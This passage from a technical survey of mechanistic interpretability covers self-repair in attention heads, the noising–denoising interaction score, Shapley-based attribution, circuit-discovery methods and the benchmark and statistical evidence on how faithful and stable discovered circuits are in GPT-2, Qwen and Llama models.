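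*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that much of what looks like self-repair is opposition already present in the normal run. In the name-completion task, the seven heads whose responses follow its proposed rule all oppose the answer before any ablation. The study also finds that zero and mean ablation can push a component outside its normal range.

Opposition can't explain every case, however. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing the name movers raised the direct contribution of backup head 10.6 from +0.07 to +0.21. The contribution was already slightly positive, so the increase can't come from reduced opposition. The head also attended to the right name in the intact model, with an average weight of 0.29, so the ablation strengthened an existing behaviour.

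*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested whether compensation is a reaction to any disturbance of a given size. It compared removing blocks of an image-recognition model with making equally large changes unrelated to what the blocks had computed. The compensation depended on what the block had computed and not on the size of the change, so a purely generic reaction is unlikely in that model. The result doesn't favour backup or opposition, because both would depend on what the block had computed.

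*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the weakening of copy suppression from the compensation by backup heads in Pythia-410M. The study first removed ten retrieval heads one after another. These heads copy information from earlier in the text. Copy suppression weakened with each removal and had almost disappeared by the tenth, while the backup heads contributed more. The study then left the retrieval heads in place but removed their output from the input to selected later heads. Copy suppression still weakened, but the backup heads no longer made up for the loss.

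By-products therefore account for a good part of the measured compensation, and there is little direct evidence that models learn to compensate for damage. It is still unclear what triggers the backup heads. In GPT-2 small, they seem to respond to something in the name movers' output other than the name. In Pythia-410M, removing the retrieval heads' direct input to the backup heads isn't enough to trigger them, so the signal probably reaches them through other components.

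## Measuring the interaction between components in GPT-2

Self-repair is one reason a component's score depends on the rest of the network. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measure this dependence by comparing noising with denoising. Both experiments switch a component between the same two values, but the rest of the network processes the clean prompt in noising and the corrupted prompt in denoising. If the two scores differ, the component's effect depends on the rest of the network. This difference is called the interaction, or INT.

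### Four outputs for one component

The input can be clean or corrupted, and so can the value of a component M, which gives four possible outputs. In the subscripts below, the first digit stands for the input and the second for M, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted.

| Output | Input | Value of M | How to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y₁₁ | clean | clean | ordinary clean run |
| Y₀₁ | corrupted | clean | denoise M |
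| Y₁₀ | clean | corrupted | noise M |
| Y₀₀ | corrupted | corrupted | ordinary corrupted run |

Denoising gives the pure indirect effect (PIE), and noising gives the natural indirect effect (NIE):

PIE = Y₀₁ − Y₀₀

NIE = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀

Subtracting the first from the second gives the interaction:

INT = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

It follows that NIE = PIE + INT.

The names can mislead readers who know Pearl's work. His natural indirect effect (NIE) keeps the input at its baseline, so it corresponds to denoising. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use VanderWeele's later convention, which calls that quantity the PIE and uses NIE for the version with the other input.

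The whole gap between the clean and corrupted outputs has three parts:

Y₁₁ − Y₀₀ = PIE + PDE + INT

The pure direct effect, PDE = Y₁₀ − Y₀₀, is the effect of switching the input from corrupted to clean while M keeps its corrupted value. As in mediation analysis, "direct" refers to every path that bypasses M. The interaction is the part of the total effect that appears only when M and the rest of the model are both clean. Noising includes all of the interaction in M's measured effect, while denoising leaves it out.

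### AND, OR and plain addition

Suppose M and the rest of the network, B, each supply a 1 when clean and a 0 when corrupted.

| Rule for the output | Y₁₁ | Y₀₁ | Y₁₀ | Y₀₀ | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| M OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| M + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Heimersheim and Nanda used these gates to show that denoising misses components joined by AND and noising misses components joined by OR. Running both experiments finds M in either case, and the sign of INT distinguishes the two gates.

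In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched for a circuit in GPT-2 small once by noising and once by denoising. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. To check the labels on the name-completion task, they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing a second AND connection made little further difference. Removing one OR connection had little effect. Removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one.

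In their circuits, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates joined heads with different functions. These labels depend on where each search stops. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections will appear only in the noising search and be mislabeled as AND. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the two circuits at about the same size.

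### Interaction as curvature

M adds its output to a residual stream that also carries everything that bypasses M. For an attention head, the bypass consists of the stream from earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer. Let δ_M be the difference between M's clean and corrupted outputs, and let δ_B be the same difference for the bypass. If z is the stream in the corrupted run, the four runs put the stream at four points:

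z, z + δ_M, z + δ_B, z + δ_M + δ_B

These are the corners of a parallelogram. The later layers turn each point into an output score, Ψ. The PIE is the change in Ψ along one side of the parallelogram, and the NIE is the change along the opposite side, which is parallel and equally long. The two scores can differ only if the slope of Ψ in M's direction changes as the bypass moves from its corrupted to its clean value. The rate at which one slope changes along another direction is a second derivative. Adding up these changes over the parallelogram gives an exact formula:

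INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

H̄ is the Hessian of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. (The correction for gradient estimates in an earlier section uses the component's own change on both sides of the Hessian. Here one side is the change in the bypass.)

The AND and OR gates fit this formula. If m and b are the two input values, AND is m·b and OR is m + b − m·b. The second derivative with respect to m and b is +1 for AND and −1 for OR. Since m and b each change by 1, INT is +1 for AND and −1 for OR.

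The formula also limits how large the interaction can be:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (greatest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

Halving both changes cuts this limit to a quarter or less, but only about halves a component's ordinary effect if the slope is steady. Interaction should therefore matter less when the two prompts produce similar activations.

INT is zero if M doesn't change, if the bypass doesn't change, or if their effects on the output are additive. The two-component network from the first section meets the last two conditions, because nothing bypasses A and the output is the sum of A's and B's values. INT is therefore zero for both components, yet noising them together lowers the output by 7, while their separate effects sum to 11. A component can therefore have no interaction with its bypass and still interact with another component when a researcher patches both.

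Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested the formula on six heads in GPT-2 small by moving each head's patched value gradually from clean to corrupted. The size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as it should if only δ_M changes and the average curvature stays about the same.

### How far noising and denoising agree

If INT were small everywhere, noising and denoising would rank components in the same order. The next table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings of all attention heads. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

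| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Name completion, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (a later year) | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Name completion, ABC prompts | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Name completion, ABC prompts | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the clean and corrupted prompts are. Similarity here can't mean the number of words that differ, because the greater-than prompts differ only in a single two-digit number, as few words as the agreement prompts, yet the correlation is about half as high. The formula refers to distances between activations and to curvature, which can't be seen in the text of a prompt. The disagreement may also be smaller than the lowest correlations suggest,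 because Spearman's measure gives equal weight to the many heads with almost no effect, whose order is partly noise.

High agreement is not a reason to prefer a contrast. Swapping the names hides the heads that detect the repetition, so none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising. With ABC prompts, induction head 5.5 ranks second in the whole model under noising, and nearly all of its score is interaction.

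Interaction is mostly absent from Tracr models, a common kind of test model. Tracr compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. In 99 of the 129 Tracr programs in InterpBench, a collection of models for testing interpretability methods, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and an operation reads only the variables it needs. A patch can interact with its bypass only when an operation combines the patched variable with another one that the corruption also changes, for instance by comparing two counts. Tracr circuits therefore don't test most of what makes trained models difficult for methods that score components one at a time.

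### Interaction scores in the name-completion circuit

Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of name-completion and ABC prompts. The next table lists one or two heads for each main pattern, with values in units of logit difference.

| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
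| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 0.254 | 0.706 | 0.960 |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 4.11 | previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |
| 11.10 | negative name mover | −0.849 | 0.021 | −0.828 |

Head 9.9 has the largest PIE in the model, but most of that effect disappears when the rest of the network is also working normally. The other two name movers and most of the backup heads that resemble them also have positive PIE and negative INT.

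The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads have a PIE close to zero and a positive INT, because an ABC prompt contains no repeated name for later heads to use. The S-inhibition heads are similar, with a PIE between −0.02 and 0.25.

The negative name movers have a negative PIE and a positive INT, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues interpret as harm that other heads partly offset. The evidence is good for head 10.7, but head 11.10 does almost the same harm in both runs. The signs also don't exactly match the published groups. Of the eight backup heads, five have a negative INT, two are close to zero, and 9.7 is clearly positive at 0.181.

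Each ranking misses a different part of the circuit. The top 26 heads by NIE include 19 of the published 26, and the seven missing heads include name mover 9.6 and several backup heads. The top 26 by PIE include only 14 of the published heads, and 5.5 is the only one of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads among them. Together the two lists contain 23 of the published heads. The remaining three, 10.7, 11.10 and 11.2, have such negative scores that they are near the bottom of both rankings. A researcher who also looks for harmful heads would find them there. Two ordinary sweeps with the right contrast would therefore have picked out every head in the circuit, along with some others.

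These are averages over many prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across pairs is larger than the average.

### Interactions between pairs of heads

INT treats the rest of the network as a single block. To find out which other heads are involved, Vaidvanathan and colleagues noise two heads together and compute the cross-interaction:

xINT(A, B) = joint effect of A and B − NIE(A) − NIE(B)

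xINT is the change in A's NIE once B is already noised. Its sign is the reverse of INT's because INT subtracts A's effect in corrupted surroundings from its effect in clean ones. In an AND gate, noising A, B or both lowers the output by 1, so xINT is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. In an OR gate, the output falls by 1 only when both are noised, so xINT is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1.

The four S-inhibition heads form 36 pairs with the nine heads that supply them with information. All 36 cross-interactions were negative, as in an AND gate, and the strongest was −0.503, between heads 8.6 and 5.5. The same four heads form eight pairs with the negative name movers, and all eight cross-interactions were positive. For example, noising head 8.6 changed the NIE of head 10.7 from −1.25 to −0.62.

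Vaidvanathan and colleagues stress that these two relationships have opposite signs. This is partly because the effects of heads 5.5 and 10.7 have opposite signs to begin with. Noising head 8.6 moves both effects towards zero, but 5.5 helps the right answer and 10.7 hurts it, so the effect of 5.5 falls while that of 10.7 rises. A positive cross-interaction is therefore evidence of redundancy only if both heads push the output in the same direction.

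The next table shows how each backup head responded when the researchers noised all three name movers. The last column is the head's NIE plus its cross-interaction with the name movers as a group.

| Head | Resembles a name mover | NIE, name movers intact | NIE, name movers noised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | yes | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10.1 | yes | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 9.0 | yes | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10.6 | yes | 0.18 | 0.27 |
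| 9.7 | no | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 11.9 | no | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 10.2 | no | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.2 | no | −0.36 | 0.24 |

Three of the four heads that resemble name movers do similar work but hardly do more of it when the name movers fail. The strongest responses came from head 10.2, which normally copies both names about equally, and head 11.2, which normally favours the wrong name but switched to favouring the correct one. Neither resemblance to a name mover nor a negative INT was a good predictor of which heads would compensate.

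This doesn't contradict the original knockout experiment, because a head could pass that experiment's 2% threshold even if its direct effect hadn't changed. The two studies also used different replacements for the name movers' outputs, averages in the first and values from a single ABC prompt in the second.

Cross-interactions also appear between MLP layers. In the greater-than task, noising GPT-2 small's MLP 1 (counted from zero) lowers the score by 0.374 and noising MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, but noising both lowers it by 1.107. The cross-interaction of +0.216 suggests that the two layers partly perform the same function. An earlier study had described the first few MLPs as a chain in which most layers depend on the ones before. A pure chain would have given only negative cross-interactions, like those measured between MLP 0 and each of the next three MLPs.

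### Ablating 144 heads costs less than ablating 26

For larger sets, every group within the set can add its own correction:

joint effect of a set = sum of the NIEs + sum of xINT over all pairs, triples and larger groups

The correction for a group is its joint effect minus the single effects and all the corrections for smaller groups. For three components, this equals the joint effect of all three, minus the joint effects of the three pairs, plus the three single effects.

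These corrections can be larger than the effects a researcher is trying to measure. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the name-completion circuit, replacing their outputs with those from ABC prompts, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they ablated all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. The larger ablation caused the smaller drop on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few unusual prompts can't explain the result.

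The 118 heads outside the circuit account for the difference. Ablating them while the circuit is intact lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Ablating them when the circuit is already gone raises it by 1.08. The cross-interaction between the two sets is about −2.52:

3.68 ≈ 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52

The model's normal logit difference on similar prompts is 3.56. A loss of 3.68 leaves almost no preference between the names, as expected when every head carries information from unrelated text. A loss of 4.75 leaves a logit difference of about 1 in favour of the wrong name. The heads outside the circuit still process the clean prompt, and without the circuit they apparently favour the repeated name.

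Scoring each of the 118 heads once could not have revealed this reversal, because a single score describes a head in only one setting.

### Whether to remove the interaction

Researchers looking for a modular explanation want a component's score to stay the same when its surroundings change, so that they can describe a head once and predict its effect after any other edit. Vaidvanathan and colleagues accept that a modular description requires explaining and controlling for interactions. PIE leaves out INT, but it still depends on the component's surroundings because it is measured in the corrupted run. In GPT-2 small, the induction heads' PIE is close to zero.

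Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue for treating interaction as a finding about the model. They compare it to epidemiology, where one study found that drinking alcohol promoted infection with the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in younger people and protected against it in older people. An average over both groups would describe neither, and the dependence on age is the more useful result. Similarly, a large INT in a language model is a sign that a component's score depends on the contrast prompt and may not carry over to joint patches.

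The warning takes only one noising and one denoising run per component. Finding the source of the interaction takes far more runs, because GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples, and more than 10^43 possible subsets. Vaidvanathan and colleagues hope that grouping heads by PIE and INT will narrow the search over combinations, but they don't claim that INT can replace it.

The evidence that INT values can be interpreted comes largely from one circuit. The name-completion heads have fairly distinct roles, which researchers had worked out before anyone measured INT. When a behaviour depends on many components with mixed roles, Vaidvanathan and colleagues expect the interactions to be mixed too, and hard to interpret. Even in GPT-2 small, the positive INT values of heads 5.5 and 10.7 alone don't show that one head helps the right answer and the other hurts it.

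### Sharing the interaction out with Shapley values

Some researchers want a single score for each component, with the scores adding up to the joint effect. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, provides such scores. To compute it, they add the components to the set one at a time, record how much each one changes the output, and average each component's changes over every possible order.

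With two components, A joins first in one order and second in the other. Its Shapley value is therefore the average of its effect alone and its effect when B is already noised:

Shapley value of A = NIE(A) + ½ · xINT(A, B)

The two components split the interaction equally. In the two-component network, A gets 7 − 2 = 5 and B gets 4 − 2 = 2, which add up to the 7 units to be explained. For larger sets, each group's correction is divided equally among its members.

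*Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) lists four conditions and notes that only the Shapley value meets all of them. The components' shares add up to the total. Two components that contribute equally to every group get equal shares. A component that never makes a difference gets nothing. If two games are added together, each component's shares are added too. An ordinary noising sweep fails the first condition whenever the corrections don't cancel. More generally, *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) proves that scores obtained by leaving out one element at a time can't be Shapley values except in a degenerate case.

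The method is practical for small sets. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses it to divide a head's importance among its query, key and value inputs. Each input can be clean or corrupted, so eight combinations are enough for an exact answer.

Shapley values sum to the total effect, but they don't distinguish two components that are both necessary from two that can replace each other. Each component has a Shapley value of ½ in both an AND gate, where its NIE is 1 and the cross-interaction is −1, and an OR gate, where its NIE is 0 and the cross-interaction is +1.

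### Pairwise scores and their limits

Giving each pair its own score keeps that distinction, but it fails when an effect depends on three components together. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the XOR of three random bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Knowing one or two of the bits doesn't help to predict the output, but knowing all three removes the entire error of ½ on the paper's scale.

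The Shapley interaction index, which averages a pair's interaction over the states of the other components, gives each pair a score of ¼ in size. It makes a three-way effect look like three weaker pairwise ones. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair zero, because it assigns the whole effect to the triple. A researcher who reads only the pair scores then sees nothing. (This holds when the index extends to triples. Stopped at pairs, it would give each of the three pairs a sixth.)

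Aghilar and colleagues propose recording how a component's effect varies with its surroundings. They chose 10 heads from the name-completion circuit and measured the logit difference for all 1,024 combinations of working and ablated heads. For each head they compare three values:

- the gain from restoring it when the other nine are ablated
- its largest gain in any combination
- its smallest gain in any combination

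A component's synergy is its largest gain across combinations minus its gain by itself, and its redundancy is its gain by itself minus its smallest gain. Previous-token head 4.11 has a gain of −0.020 by itself but a synergy of 0.461, so it helps only when certain other components are working. Name mover head 9.9 has a gain of −0.052 by itself and 0.534 in its best combination.

Synergy and redundancy can't be negative by this definition, and picking the extremes of 512 measurements tends to exaggerate both, so the differences between pairs of heads are more informative. Pairs of induction and S-inhibition heads had an average synergy of 0.383 and a redundancy of 0.003, which agrees with the AND-like relationship that Vaidvanathan and colleagues found. Duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 had no synergy and a redundancy of 0.226, as expected of two heads that both supply the position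 of the repeated name.

Pairs of name movers had more synergy (0.272) than redundancy (0.165), and so did pairs of S-inhibition heads (0.200 against 0.039), so heads with the same role were not mainly redundant. This fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' finding that OR gates join heads with the same role, but the two studies measure different things. A pair of heads can be synergistic in one context and redundant in another, and Chen's labels cover only connections into a shared receiver.

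Measuring every combination stops being possible well before a set includes all the heads of a modern model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, sample the combinations instead. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they took three layers at a time, 96 heads in all, and proceeded as follows:

1. Set random subsets of the heads to zero and record the model's accuracy on history questions.
2. Train a set of decision trees to predict the accuracy from which heads are working.
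3. Convert the trees into a sum of terms, each for one group of heads, and keep the largest terms.

Simple formulas convert these terms into Shapley values or any of the common pairwise scores. When Butler and colleagues used the terms to choose which heads to remove, the model stayed more accurate than when they chose heads using a linear model without interactions. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in layers 30 to 32 than in the early layers.

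The shortcut relies on large interactions occurring among components that also matter in smaller groups. The three-way XOR is an extreme exception, and the decision trees did worse on such functions in simulations. Butler and colleagues also concede that people find interactions harder to interpret than single scores.

Single scores may be enough for finding a few heads whose removal damages a skill. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for arithmetic word problems, using a method that ignores interactions. With 300 evaluations over all 1,024 heads, it did about as well as ProxySPEX did with 500 evaluations over 96 heads. ProxySPEX normally gets 5,000 evaluations for a search of that size, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better at its best. It does suggest that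 researchers can find such heads with few evaluations and without modelling interactions. Predicting the effect of removing a particular set of heads is harder, and the most reliable way to do it is to patch the whole set together.

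## From single-component scores to circuits

To turn patching scores into a circuit, researchers usually rank every component or edge by its score, keep the k highest-scoring ones, and ablate the rest together. They then measure how faithfully the remainder reproduces the full model's behaviour. This test changes thousands of parts at once, although each score came from changing only one. As Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out, the faithfulness gap is the joint effect of noising everything outside the circuit. It therefore includes all the interactions among the excluded parts, which a ranking by individual scores doesn't account for.

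### Testing edges in turn

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced, takes some of these interactions into account by testing each edge in the circuit as it stands at that moment:

1. Choose a graph of the model's components, a task and a threshold τ.
2. Start with the whole model and visit the components from the output back to the input.
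3. For each edge into a component, replace the value it carries with the value from the corrupted run. If the output changes by less than τ, remove the edge for good.
4. Continue until no untested edges remain.

In the OR gate, A and B each score zero under noising, so a top-k ranking drops both and the circuit fails. If ACDC tests A first, it removes A because B is still there, then keeps B because the output now depends on it. The resulting circuit works but contains only one of the two components, and the order of the tests determines which one. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) calls this order an important setting of the algorithm.

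The threshold also limits only the damage from each removal, so a thousand removals that each change the output by just under 0.01 could add up to a change of nearly 10. ACDC is slow on large models because it must rerun the model for every edge.

### Learning a mask over all edges

Mask learning treats the choice of edges as one optimisation problem. Each edge gets a number z between 0 and 1, and in a typical version the edge carries a mixture of its two values:

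value carried = z · clean value + (1 − z) · corrupted value

Gradient descent then adjusts all the z's together to minimise

KL divergence from the full model + λ · (sum of the z's)

The second term rewards small circuits, and λ sets its weight. After training, researchers round each z to 0 or 1. The gradient for one edge comes from runs in which many other edges are partly ablated, so joint effects influence the result. But in the OR gate, the size penalty still favours keeping only one of the two components.

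In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) applied edge pruning to CodeLlama-13B, a model about 100 times larger than those in most automated circuit searches. The drawback is that edge pruning requires extra memory and changes to the model's architecture, according to *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025).

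### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared methods for finding circuits in GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks were name completion, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and grade-school science questions. They tested only some combinations of model and task, partly because the smaller models can't do every task. For example, they tested GPT-2 small only on name completion.

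They normalised faithfulness so that 0 is the score with every edge ablated and 1 is the full model's score:

f(C) = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(N) − m(∅) )

Here m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the empty circuit. To avoid favouring one circuit size, they measured f at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and summarised the resulting curve in two ways:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
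- The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best.

CPR and CMD can rank circuits differently. Suppose helpful edges add 7 to the logit difference and opposing edges subtract 3, for a total of 4. A circuit with only the helpful edges has f = 7/4 = 1.75, which raises CPR but makes CMD worse. CPR is suited to finding whatever supports a behaviour, but explaining everything the model does on the task calls for CMD.

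The table gives CMD for the combinations on which the researchers ran all the main methods. The last column gives the AUROC for a small model trained to contain a known name-completion circuit. AUROC is the chance that a random edge inside that circuit ranks above a random edge outside it.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | AUROC on the known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
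| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, moving the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, moving the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Mask learning (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Mueller and colleagues rate EAP-IG with interpolated inputs best on average across all tasks and both scores. The mask-learning method, uniform gradient sampling (UGS), matched it on the names task but not on multiple choice, and needed too much memory for the larger models. Circuits made of whole components did badly because including a component counts as including all its outgoing edges.

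The weak results for exact patching are surprising, since EAP only approximates the same effects. Mueller and colleagues mention that effects measured one at a time may poorly predict joint effects, but that problem affects EAP too. Their other suggestion, that they could not run exact patching on as many examples, is a better explanation of why EAP performed better.

However, joint effects may help explain why EAP-IG works well. As its inputs move from one prompt to the other, all the components change together. Along this path, the slope for one component rises from 0 to 1 in an AND gate and falls from 1 to 0 in an OR gate. The average is ½ in both cases, which is the Shapley value. Noising or denoising alone would miss one of the two gates. EAP-IG still produces a simple ranking, but its scores reflect more than one state of the other components.

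CMD is a poor measure of how well a method finds small circuits, because it gives equal weight to equal ranges of size. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at any size up to 2% of the edges (about 650 edges in GPT-2 small) and everything from 5% upwards would have a CMD of about 0.035, close to the leading methods' scores on name completion. But circuits with fewer than 650 edges are the ones a person might hope to understand.

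### The 2025 shared task

In 2025, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, turned the benchmark into a competition. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report eight methods from three teams in the circuit track in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. One version averaged the scores from EAP and both forms of EAP-IG. Another used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for learning a mask. A third averaged all four sets of scores. The next table gives CPR, for which higher is better.

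| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, moving the inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Average of three gradient scores | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Mask learning started from EAP-IG | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Average of all four | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

Nikankin and colleagues changed how EAP-IG scores are used to select edges. They recomputed the scores on many resamples of the training data and dropped edges whose sign was unstable. They reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, filled the rest by absolute value, and used integer programming to pick the final set. This gave some of the lowest CMDs, including 0.02 on the names task in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen-2.5. But on multiple choice in Llama-3.1 its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for plain EAP-IG.

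Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Their CMD for name completion was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, which is not much better than random. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is a clear winner and that the best one depends on the score.

### How much joint effects help

Starting mask learning from EAP-IG shows fairly cleanly what joint training adds to a single-score ranking. Joint training raised CPR by 28% for names in GPT-2 small, by 5% for names in Qwen-2.5 and not at all for multiple choice. CMD hardly changed (0.03, 0.02 and 0.07, compared with 0.03, 0.02 and 0.08). For names in Qwen-2.5, averaging three gradient scores helped more than learning a mask.

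A newer comparison is far more favourable to methods that test edges jointly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2% to 15%. This doesn't directly contradict the benchmark results, because the benchmark didn't include ACDC. Accuracy is also a stricter measure than the logit difference, because it can drop to zero when a third word overtakes the right answer. ACDC also checks the output after every removal, whereas a top-k ranking does not.

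These results suggest that joint methods have little advantage when the score averages over many large circuits, but can have a very large advantage at a particular circuit size. It is uncertain how often the large advantage occurs, because the evidence for it comes from one study's choice of method, not from a broad comparison.

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

All these comparisons rely on faithfulness, which depends on details of the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) identifies six choices behind every such test: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or edges, what replacement values to use, which token positions to patch, which direction to patch in, and whether to patch the circuit or everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies it reviews made the same choices.

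They then retested the 26-head name-completion circuit, which had originally reached 87% of the model's logit difference. They varied whether they ablated heads or edges, whether they used mean or resample ablation, and whether they ablated at specific token positions or all of them. Some versions of the test gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. With edge ablation at specific positions, which best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, the median score was well over 100%.

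A circuit's score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 7, and the circuit's are 3 and 5. Dividing the averages gives 100%, but averaging the two ratios (300% and 71%) gives 186%. Miller and colleagues found substantially higher scores for the name-completion circuit when they averaged the ratios. Scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The average can therefore be near 100% even when the circuit behaves quite unlike the model on many prompts.

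### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, asked what an ideal circuit would look like and turned the answer into three tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's score has no statistical relation to the full model's score.
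- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing an edge from a path added at random.

Two circuits compiled from programs passed all three tests. The induction circuit from a small transformer passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The circuits for name completion and the greater-than task, both in GPT-2 small, failed all three. Removing about 20% of the edges in the name-completion circuit and about 50% in the greater-than circuit left faithfulness roughly unchanged.

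Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a pass means only that the test found no violation. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss violations.

Both failed circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so removing a random tenth of the edges can do more harm than removing everything outside the published circuit. In another test, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out either circuit alone when using matched prompts, but not when using zero ablation. The matched-prompt result agrees with the later result for 144 and 26 heads.

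### Different circuits from the same data

A search can also return a different circuit each time it runs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran EAP-based searches on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using name completion, subject–verb agreement and the greater-than task. They resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and ran a search on each resample. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared edges by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them (the Jaccard index).

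The average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561. Two 100-edge circuits with that index share about 72 edges. The average was 0.790 with newly generated datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

Some of this variation comes from the model and some from the estimates. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was typically about half the mean effect. For EAP estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

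The search settings mattered even more in some cases. On the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, six of seven configurations gave circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts. One of these circuits had 28 edges and another had 10, and their reported overlap index of 0.086 means that they shared only three. The name-completion circuits had similarly low overlaps, but they disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so they are better evidence of failed searches than of several good explanations.

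### How a faithful circuit can have the wrong parts

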